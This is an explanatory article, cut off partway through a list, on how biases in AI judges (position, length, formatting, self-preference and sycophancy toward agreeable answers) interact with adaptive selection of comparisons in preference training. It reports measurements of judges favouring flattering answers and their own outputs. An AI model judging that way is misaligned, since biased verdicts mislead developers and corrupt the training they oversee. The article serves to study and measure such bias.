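# How AI judge biases compound when the comparisons to be judged are chosen adaptively

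## AI judges, biased verdicts and the choice of what to judge

An AI judge is a language model that grades the answers of other language models, either by scoring one answer or by picking the better of two. Developers use AI judges in place of human raters because they are fast and cheap, but their verdicts are biased towards long answers, answers in a particular position in the prompt, answers from their own model and answers with an agreeable tone. Developers also choose which answers to compare and seldom use a random sample. The choice often depends on earlier verdicts or on a model trained on them, and statisticians call such a choice adaptive. Choosing adaptively saves a lot of money, but it also determines which of the judge's errors get into the data, so the same bias can do more or less harm than it would in a random sample.

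### What an AI judge does

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the ordinary judge as a function that takes the answer under evaluation and a fixed context, such as a scoring rubric or a reference answer, and returns a verdict. This judge cannot run the code in an answer or look up a fact. Newer "agentic" judges can, but the ordinary kind still suits open-ended chat answers, where there is often nothing to look up. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) classifies verdicts as scores, rankings or selections. The pairwise form matters most for training. A comparison consists of one prompt and two candidate answers in a given order, and the verdict is the answer the judge picks.

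The practice got its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also found that the judges favored certain positions and wordy answers, and tested whether they favored their own output, with less conclusive results. Despite these biases, the high agreement persuaded people to use the method, and reasonably so, but the figure is an average over one particular collection of comparisons and could be different for another.

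The largest use of AI judges is probably in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a model to predict their preferences, then train a language model to write answers that the fitted model scores highly. AI feedback replaces the people with an AI judge. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale case, a language model picked whichever of two answers better fitted a written principle. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two sources of feedback on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found comparable results. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a human preference label at roughly $1 to more than $10 and that of an AI label at less than a cent.

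AI judges also rank models. Two models answer the same prompt, the judge picks the better answer, and the results of many such comparisons produce a leaderboard. Judges also help select answers at the time of use, through best-of-N sampling. A model writes N answers to one prompt, the judge or a model trained on its verdicts scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In each of these uses, the verdict replaces a human preference that nobody has measured for that comparison.

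### Quality gaps, bias and log-odds

Most of this work is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model published in 1952. It gives each answer a quality score, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, the quality gap. If an answer wins with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1 − p), and the model sets the natural logarithm of those odds, the log-odds, equal to the quality gap. With a gap of 0, each answer is equally likely to win. With a gap of 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the better answer wins 73% of the time. It wins 88% of the time with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these figures, so comparisons can reveal only differences in quality.

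"Quality" here means quality by the standard the judge stands in for, usually the preferences of some human population. People's preferences differ, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats whose preferences to estimate as a central statistical challenge. But a single average human standard is enough for tracing a judge's errors.

A biased judge departs from that standard in a patterned way. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write the pattern as two extra terms. The log-odds that the judge picks the answer shown first are

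log-odds = quality gap + c × (difference in a bias feature) + position term

A bias feature is any property other than quality that affects the verdict, such as length or authorship. The coefficient c gives the strength and direction of the bias, and the position term represents a constant preference for the first or the second answer. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, in which the judge's log-odds equal the human log-odds plus a deviation specific to that judge, which can combine many features. Both versions are simplifications, since a real judge may not reward each extra sentence equally, but they are good enough to work with.

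In an invented example, answer A is better than answer B by 1 on the log-odds scale, so humans would pick A 73% of the time. B is one unit longer, and the judge adds c = 1.5 to an answer's log-odds for each extra unit of length. Ignoring position, the judge's log-odds for A are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so A wins only 38% of the time. If the judge also adds 0.35 for whichever answer comes first, A wins 46% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives about 38% again, which is why Zheng and colleagues suggested running the judge twice with the answers swapped. Swapping doesn't remove the length bias, because B is longer in either position.

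An answer's apparent quality is its quality plus the judge's bonus for its bias features, such as length. If A has quality 2 and B has quality 1, and only B gets the length bonus of 1.5, their apparent qualities are 2 and 2.5. The judge's verdicts reflect apparent quality, which is higher for B even though A is the better answer.

### Random and systematic error

An AI judge makes both random and systematic errors, which call for different remedies. Random error makes its verdicts vary, so it may change its pick when it is run again or when the prompt is reworded slightly. Systematic error biases its verdicts in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur. The position and length terms above are systematic.

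Collecting more verdicts reduces random error but not bias. If a judge has no bias and the quality gap is 1, a single verdict is wrong 27% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent verdicts is wrong less than once in a million. If the judge has the length bias from the example, the majority of 101 verdicts picks the worse answer more than 99 times in 100, and adding verdicts makes that error more likely.

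Consistency is therefore a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had two OpenAI models label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its own verdict more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%, so they chose GPT-4 for their experiments. That was sensible for reducing random error, but a judge that always picked the longer answer would repeat itself 100% of the time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high-noise and low-bias, while AI preference data are low-noise and high-bias. If that is right, a developer who switches from human to AI labels gets less noise, which paying for more labels could have averaged out, and more bias, which would remain however many labels they bought.

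### From verdicts to a trained model

A reward model is trained on verdicts to give any single answer a score. Developers usually start from a language model and add a small final layer that returns one number. They feed it pairs in which the judge has chosen one answer and rejected the other, and adjust it to minimize the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The loss is 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 points, 0.69 when the two tie, and 3.05 when the chosen answer trails by 3. This fits the Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, so a reward model trained on a biased judge's verdicts estimates apparent quality. Liu and colleagues show that in the simplest version, where the score is a weighted sum of features, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If length,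 or anything correlated with it, is among the features, it can get its own weight. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the verdicts, without a separate reward model, because the language model can serve as its own. The implicit reward of an answer is β × log(π/π_ref), where π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may differ from the copy. Doubling an answer's probability relative to the frozen copy adds 0.69β to its implicit reward. Training uses these implicit rewards in the same loss as before, which widens the gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers, and it makes the largest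 adjustments on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A length bias in the verdicts can then directly affect the model's writing, with no separate reward model for a developer to examine first.

### Why developers select comparisons

Even at a cent per label, judging every possible comparison is expensive, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) draws candidate answers from a pool of 30 language models, which makes 435 possible pairs for every prompt. Judging them all would cost over $4 a prompt, and training sets have many thousands of prompts. A selection rule, which the research literature calls an acquisition function, picks which comparisons go to the judge or which of its verdicts the developer keeps. With a good selection rule, *ActiveUltraFeedback* matched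 or beat datasets built without adaptive selection while using as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

What makes a comparison worth paying for? One answer comes from the statistics of the Bradley-Terry model. The information in a verdict is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip, about 0.20 for a quality gap of 1 and only 0.05 for a gap of 3. A verdict that everyone could have predicted teaches little. This argues for close-pair selection, which favours comparisons whose outcome is most uncertain. (The two answers should still differ in their features, as Liu and colleagues note, or even a surprising verdict has little to teach.)

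There is also a good case for the opposite policy, decisive-pair selection, which favours comparisons with a large gap, either predicted by a model beforehand or shown by the judge's verdict afterwards. Muldrew and colleagues sent GPT-4 the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, reasoning that a model learns most where it is confidently wrong. Melikidze and colleagues instead build on the "delta learning hypothesis" that the difference in quality between two training answers matters more than how good either one is. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 applied this hypothesis without a judge by pairing a large model's answers with those of a small model from the same family.

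A comparison's decisiveness is how clear-cut the judge finds it, meaning how far the judge's probability is from one half, measured as the absolute value of the log-odds. If the judge gives one answer a 60% chance, the decisiveness is 0.4; at 90% it is 2.2. A high value can come from bias as well as from a difference in quality. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer by two units, and let c be 1.5 as before. The judge's log-odds are then 3 and it picks the longer answer 95% of the time, so a rule that selects decisive pairs will rate this one highly.

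Developers usually validate a judge on comparisons drawn more or less at random (the reference distribution), then use it on comparisons chosen by the selection rule (the selected distribution). Du and colleagues point out that biases can cancel out on the reference distribution but not on the selected one. For example, a judge's preference for longer answers may favour the better answer about as often as the worse one in a random sample, but nothing ensures that a selection rule will keep that balance.

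### What "amplification" means

The worry that selection amplifies a judge's bias can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. In each case, the natural baseline is the same judge with the same number of comparisons drawn at random.

People who say that an AI judge's biases compound may mean that the judge picks the worse answer more often among the adaptively selected comparisons than in a random sample. They may instead mean that the reward model, or the language model trained with DPO, ends up giving more weight to length or another bias feature. The share of wrong labels can fall while this weight rises, because a correct label can still train the model to favor length if the better answer is also the longer one.

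Compounding is amplification that grows over rounds. Muldrew and colleagues generate answers with the latest version of their model, select pairs using its implicit rewards, have GPT-4 judge them, retrain the model on the verdicts, and repeat. Melikidze and colleagues draw answers from a fixed pool of models, but they retrain a reward model on each batch of verdicts and use it to select the next batch of pairs. In both loops, the judge's early verdicts affect which pairs it judges later. If the first round's verdicts teach the retrained model a preference for longer answers, the second round can include more pairs that differ in length. In Muldrew and colleagues' loop, which also retrains the model that writes the answers, the answers themselves can become longer.

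## How large each bias is and which comparisons it affects

The harm a bias does depends on its size relative to the quality gap between the answers. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to one answer's log-odds for a reason unrelated to quality. If the two answers are equally good, it picks the favoured one 62% of the time. If the other answer is better by 3 on the same scale, the judge picks the better one 92% of the time, instead of 95% without the bias. A bias this small does nearly all its damage in close comparisons. A bonus of 3, like the one for length in the earlier example, can produce a decisive verdict on its own.

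Few studies report biases on this scale. Most report the share of verdicts that change under some manipulation, which depends on the test set as well as the judge. The same judge appears more biased on a set with many close pairs, so a large difference between two studies may come only from their different pairs.

### Position

Researchers test for position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. When answer A comes first, the log-odds that the judge picks it are the apparent gap (the difference in apparent quality) plus the position term. When A comes second, they are the apparent gap minus the position term. Half the sum of the two log-odds is therefore the apparent gap, and half their difference is the position term. In the earlier example, the judge picked A 46% of the time in first place and 30% in second. The log-odds are about −0.15 and −0.85, which give an apparent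 gap of −0.5 and a position term of 0.35. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two orders together separate these quantities and that a single order cannot.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) records the scores the model assigns to the letters A, B and C (for a tie) in each order of the answers, which gives the log-odds directly. Most studies have only the verdicts and report a flip rate, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot in both orders, and so prefers a different answer each time.

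In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian, with each summary about a tenth as long as the article. Four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, changed its pick when the order was swapped on 24% of pairs under the better of two prompt layouts. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53% under the worse one.

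Some of those flips are random error. A judge with no position bias that picks at random between two equal answers will choose the same slot twice half the time. Random flips favor the first and second slots equally often, while position bias makes them favor one slot more. If verdicts follow the log-odds model with a constant position term b, the rate at which the first slot wins twice, divided by the rate at which the second slot wins twice, equals e^(2b). The quality gaps cancel because they have opposite signs in the two orders.

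Zarei and colleagues' rates give rough values for b. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot twice on 52% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1%, so b is about 2.0. At that size, position alone would make the judge pick the first of two equal summaries 88% of the time. The other seven combinations of judge and layout give values between 0.04 and 0.8. The lowest is for GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first. It chose one slot twice on 11% of pairs and the other twice on 12%, so nearly all of its 24% flip rate looks like random error.

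The favoured slot also depends on the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. When Zarei and colleagues moved the article from before the summaries to after them, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from favouring the first slot to favouring the second. A position bias measured with one prompt template therefore may not hold for another.

Good judges have lower flip rates on other test sets. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the worse one has superficial appeal. The flip rate was 0.320 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and between 0.117 and 0.147 for the MiniMax M2 series.

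Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measure bias with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They start from pairs of answers with a human preference label, change one irrelevant property to favour the worse answer, and count how many of the judge's correct verdicts become wrong. To test for position bias, they move the better answer from first place to second. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 8% to 10% of their correct verdicts, Qwen3-8B lost 46% and GPT-3.5 lost 53%. This test detects only a preference for the first position, so a judge that favours the second would do well on it.

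Random error inflates these figures too, especially for strong judges. Across all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 verdicts for the worse and 118 for the better, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran each LLMBar comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, because many of its correct verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. The paper still came close to dismissing position bias, based on a test in which five judges compared pairs of identical answers and the preference for the first slot exceeded the preference for the second by at most 0.04. Identical answers are probably too easy a test. The judges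 could declare a tie, and Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that much weaker judges always did so when the answers were identical.

Position should matter most in close comparisons. If a judge always picks the answer with the higher log-odds, position changes its choice only when the apparent gap is smaller than the position term. Shi and colleagues' systematic study of position bias (2025), which Zarei and colleagues cite, found that the bias is stronger when the quality gap is smaller. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also describes experiments in which position bias varied with the difference in quality.

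The gap that matters is the one the judge perceives, though, and it can be hard to recognise from outside. In the summarization study, pairs on which a judge flipped were barely more alike than the others, with an average text similarity of 0.876 against 0.868, but nearly all the pairs were close to paraphrases, so similarity varied little. On LLMBar, most careful people would see which answer is better, yet the MiniMax judges still flip on 12% to 15% of pairs. This is probably because the worse answer's superficial appeal almost offsets its lower quality, so a large quality gap looks small to the judge.

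The order of the answers occasionally has a very large effect. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how far graded pairwise judgments shifted when the two answers were swapped. Judges that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning always had a lower mean squared shift, even when their mean absolute shift was higher. Squaring gives extra weight to large shifts, so written reasoning seems to produce a few comparisons in which position has an extreme effect.

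### Length

A judge that prefers longer answers may be right, because they often contain more. Before Zarei and colleagues imposed their length limit, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which a judge picked a winner, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Under the limit, it won 57%. The unrestricted longer summaries may also have covered more of the article, so the drop can't all be attributed to bias. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of a preference for length itself either, because the average difference was then about one word. Something else that correlates with length is a more likely cause.

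To separate the effect of length from that of substance, Yang, Hou and Yang padded answers with a fixed, innocuous string. They found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. A fixed string is an easier test for judges than real padding, which is fluent and on topic.

Soumik used more natural padding, having a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share on which it prefers the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a margin of six, which is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter answers but much better evidence that it doesn't share Llama's preference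 for longer ones.

Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version, at rates between 88% and 100%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore favor longer answers only when the extra length adds content, while the Llama and Gemini judges favor them either way. Correcting every judge's verdicts by the same amount for length would overcorrect some of them.

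If no verdicts were ties, a score of +0.44 would mean that the padded answer won 72% of the time, or log-odds of 0.94. Tripling the length would then be worth about as much, on average, as a quality gap of 1. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where they rewrote answers to be wordier but otherwise the same. Models preferred the wordy version 60% of the time, or log-odds of about 0.4. Both conversions treat the share of wins across many pairs as the judge's probability on each pair. But a judge could reach 72% by being certain about every pair and wrong about most of them, so we can infer little from the conversions about how decisive its individual verdicts are.

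Length can lead a judge to choose the worse answer. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11% of its correct verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 23%, o4-mini 31% and GPT-3.5 66%. Auto-J, a model trained specifically as a judge, lost 74%. Seven reward models lost between 13% and 38%.

The reward models also return scores, which allow a finer measurement. Averaged over all the biases that apply to the two least biased models, the manipulation shrank the better answer's lead from 4.36 to 4.01 in one and from 9.15 to 8.54 in the other. If score differences are log-odds, as they are under the usual training loss, the typical shift is about half a unit. That is too small to matter in most comparisons, but both models lost 11% of their correct verdicts, presumably where the lead was small or the shift was unusually large.

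Under the simple model, the position term contributes the same amount to every comparison because there are only two slots. Differences in length have no fixed limit, which matters for selection. If the bonus keeps growing with length, a very long answer can win decisively over an equally good short one, even if the judge's bias per word is modest. The published tests mostly use one level of padding, so they don't show how far the bonus keeps growing.

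Formatting may be a larger problem than length. Soumik's judges compared the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose, and four of the five favoured markdown with a score of +0.40 or more. On a sample of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Longer answers often have more formatting, so a length bias measured in ordinary data can be partly a preference for formatting.

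### Self-preference

A judge may pick its own answers most of the time because they are better. If its answers are better in 70% of comparisons, an unbiased judge would choose them about 70% of the time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues could not separate this explanation from bias because they had no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) measures self-preference using pairs of answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good answers from the others, with each pair shown in both orders. Self-preference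 is the share of these pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs in which neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times on 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of +0.307. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer both times on 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three did neither, so "self-preference" is a misleading name for the bias in about half of these judges.

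LongCat's result is large. Even if every remaining pair had gone consistently to the other answer, LongCat's own answers would have won by 2.9 to 1, the ratio that a quality gap of slightly more than 1 would produce.

However, the baseline doesn't account for what sort of answer the judge prefers. It counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so it always equals half the rate at which the judge keeps its choice after the swap. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would therefore still get a positive score. The definition of equal quality also depends on two AI judges. When three human experts grouped a set of deliberately difficult answers by quality, they agreed with the automatic method on about 80% of pairs.

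*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style altogether by having ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 single-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated these selections on a 7-point scale without knowing who had made them. A simple classifier could still identify the model responsible for a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

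In the raw scores, some judges rated their own selections much higher than the others. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". The "own" label raised the average rating by about 0.42 points relative to the "other" label, and the true source made almost no difference. The experiment used pairs of selections that the judge had earlier rated within 0.25 points of each other, so the average effect of the labels was large enough to reverse the order of any pair.

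These results are compatible if judges that favour their own answers do so mostly because of the writing style. Yang, Hu and colleagues' judges saw full text, and many showed a preference for their own answers. Chae and colleagues' judges saw no generated text and showed almost no such preference until the researchers added a label. When a developer compares answers from the judge's own model family with answers from others, a preference for the family's style distorts the result just as a preference for its name does, but hiding the names removes only the effect of the label.

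Self-preference probably acts mainly in close comparisons. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured it only on pairs of equal quality, so their figures don't show whether it can outweigh a large difference in quality. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of the self-preference they observed to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. If that is right, self-preference should be worst on difficult questions, where judges are least certain.

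### Sycophancy and confident tone

A sycophantic judge prefers answers that agree with the user or flatter them. To isolate this bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to be more agreeable, then rewrite that version to remove the agreement, so that both versions being compared were rewrites. Three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Four reward models were much closer to the human rate.

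JudgeBiasBench reports far more reassuring results, at least for good judges. When Zhou and colleagues added flattery to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 8% of its correct verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 9% and o4-mini 15%. Among weaker judges, GPT-3.5 lost 40% and Auto-J 50%. The reward models lost 11% to 21%.

Both studies used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge, so the choice of judges alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* the two answers have roughly the same content and differ almost only in flattery, whereas in JudgeBiasBench the flattering answer is also the worse one. These results suggest that sycophancy decides many comparisons between equal answers but seldom outweighs a quality difference that a strong judge can see.

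JudgeBiasBench reports similar figures for assertiveness, a preference for answers that sound certain over hedged ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 6% of its correct verdicts and o4-mini lost 10%. Prometheus-7B-V2.0, another model trained specifically as a judge, lost 68%. Assertiveness may be the more worrying of the two biases for training, since sensible answers to difficult questions often need hedging.

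The evidence here is thinner than for length or position. Neither study varied the size of the quality gap or included a judge released in 2026. The benchmark also uses a filter that makes strong judges look less biased than they are. After each rewrite, Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the two answers again, and kept the pair only if it still preferred the better one. This guards against rewrites that accidentally reverse the quality order, but it also discards pairs in which flattery led a strong judge to prefer the worse answer. The filter kept 295 of the 500 sycophancy pairs. The length and assertiveness pairs went through the same filter, so strong judges' low rates on those biases may also be underestimates.

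### Comparing two answers or scoring one

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that a judge's biases toward wordy answers and an authoritative tone were worse when it compared two answers directly than when it scored each one alone. They argue that seeing two answers side by side makes it easy for a judge to prioritize superficial attributes. They had the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them, which improved its accuracy on LLMBar.

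*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows how much more definite a forced choice can look than separate scores for the same answers. Two OpenAI judges each compared 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair, and also scored each answer on its own 50 times. The average difference between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners, though on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in the majority of runs on 21 of the 29 questions. However, a small gap in scores doesn't prove that the answers were equally good, because most of them scored above 9, where the scale had little room to show a difference.

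Scoring answers one at a time removes position bias, because there is only one position, but it doesn't remove the other biases. Reward models score each answer alone, and length bias still flipped up to 38% of the correct verdicts from the seven in JudgeBiasBench. Chae and colleagues' labels also shifted ratings of selections judged one at a time.

Self-preference might even be worse with single scores. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that a judge that recognises its own formatting can raise its scores for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity all at once. When they had judges choose between two answers on each of these dimensions, with the majority deciding the winner, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. The drop may have come from splitting up the judgment rather than from comparing answers directly, so it is weak evidence against Jeong and colleagues' finding. But it does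 show that switching to single scores can't fix every bias.

### Stronger judges

Better models are still biased, but clearly less so on position and padding. Across the eight judges in Yang, Hou and Yang's audit, accuracy on LLMBar and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46% of the time, which is below chance, as one might expect from a judge easily drawn to the wrong answer's superficial appeal.

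But the improvement levels off. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest MiniMax model in the audit, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, the highest rate in its series. No upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next significantly improved accuracy on any dataset.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs poorly predicts its accuracy when a bias feature favours the wrong answer. Two reward models in JudgeBiasBench had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%, but the manipulations made the first wrong on 23% of the pairs it had judged correctly and the second on 11%. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padding more strongly than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that stronger models often showed no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes showed more.

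Even the best models also have trouble judging quality in some domains. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5. They kept 92 pairs that were decisive by the human standard, meaning that the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The researchers' own rate of agreement was an estimated 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the results are weak evidence about which model judges best.

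TASTE measures accuracy, so it can't show which bias features moved the verdicts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence, though, that when two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one fitted the question. The benchmark matters here because even a small bias can decide the verdict when a judge can barely detect quality. The real quality gap then adds almost nothing to the judge's log-odds, however large the gap looks to an expert. A model that judges chat answers well can still have this problem when it judges research.

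The sizes in the table below come from different test sets, so they are not comparable from row to row.

| Bias | Measured size | Comparisons it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Verdict flips on 24% to 53% of near-equal summaries (Zarei and colleagues) and on 12% to 32% of LLMBar pairs (Yang, Hou and Yang) | Mostly those the judge finds close; under one judge and prompt layout, strong enough to give a decisive verdict |
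| Length | Net preference for padded answers from +0.44 to −0.12 (Soumik); 11% to 74% of correct verdicts lost (Zhou and colleagues) | Close pairs, and unequal pairs in which the worse answer is longer; large length differences could give decisive verdicts |
| Self-preference | +0.31 to −0.23 on pairs of equal quality (Yang, Hu and colleagues); labels shift ratings by about 0.4 points out of 7 (Chae and colleagues) | Pairs of similar quality, especially where the judge is unsure or can see who wrote what |
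| Sycophancy | Judges choose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, people about 50% (Bharadwaj and colleagues); 8% to 50% of correct verdicts lost (Zhou and colleagues) | Mostly pairs with similar content; weaker judges also fail on unequal pairs |

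## How selection rules decide what the judge sees

A judge whose bias matters only in close comparisons will make more errors if the selection rule sends it a larger share of them. Most rules start from a prediction of how each comparison would turn out, usually from a model trained on earlier verdicts. Rules differ in how they use the prediction, and some select exactly the pairs that others would skip.

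### Looking for confident mistakes

Active Preference Learning, which Muldrew and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the older rules. In each round the learner, a small language model in training with DPO, answers each of a few thousand prompts twice, and the rule ranks the pairs of answers by the gap in the learner's implicit reward, r:

gap = |r(answer 1) − r(answer 2)|

GPT-4 judges the 128 pairs with the largest gaps. The learner then returns to its original weights and trains on all the verdicts so far. In the first round, the learner is still identical to its frozen reference copy, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule cannot rank the pairs. As expected, selection did no better than random sampling after that round's 128 verdicts.

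The rationale comes from how DPO corrects a model, since the correction from each pair is proportional to a weight, σ(r_rejected − r_chosen). The weight is 0.95 if the learner scored the rejected answer 3 points higher, 0.5 if it scored the two answers equally, and 0.05 if it scored the chosen answer 3 points higher. A pair with a large predicted gap therefore produces a large correction if the verdict contradicts the learner's ranking and almost none if the verdict agrees with it.

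How well this rule works depends on how often the learner is wrong. If it is wrong half the time on pairs with a gap of 3, the average weight is 0.5, the same as for a tie. If it is well calibrated, it is wrong on only 5% of such pairs and the average weight is 0.09. By this measure, the rule beats picking ties only when the learner is wrong more than half the time on the pairs it is most confident about. That could happen early in training, and Muldrew and colleagues found that their rule selected many pairs on which the learner was confidently wrong.

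The gains over random pairs were modest. On movie reviews, the trained model beat the original one 82% of the time after 256 verdicts, against 76% with random pairs. By 768 verdicts, the rates were 90% and 88%. After 512 verdicts, the model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 60% of the time, against 56% with random pairs.

All of this assumes that the oracle, the source of the verdicts, is correct. But when a confident learner and the judge disagree, the judge may be wrong. If the learner rightly prefers answer A by 3 and a length bias makes GPT-4 pick B, the wrong verdict gets a weight of 0.95, about twenty times the weight a correct one would get. The reported win rates couldn't reveal this problem, because GPT-4 also did the evaluation. Muldrew and colleagues randomized the order of the answers, which stops position bias from consistently helping one kind of answer, but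 a preference for length or tone would affect both training and evaluation.

### Rules that use uncertainty

The ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline of Melikidze and colleagues makes it possible to compare nine selection rules on the same prompts and answers. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt. An ensemble of 20 small neural networks then predicts a reward for each answer, using features from an existing reward model. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to be close for answers like those already judged and to differ more for others. The average prediction serves as the predicted reward, and the spread gives a range around it. The rule picks two answers, the judge scores them, and the ensemble retrains after every 64 prompts.

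To see how the rules differ, suppose the predicted ranges are 1.8 to 2.2 for answer A, 1.5 to 2.1 for B, −2.0 to −1.0 for C and −1.5 to 1.5 for D.

- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random value from each range and takes the answer with the highest, then repeats the draw until a different answer wins. Only A and B can win here, so it picks A and B.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest answer from one draw and the lowest from another. It usually picks A and C, though B sometimes replaces A, and D occasionally replaces C.
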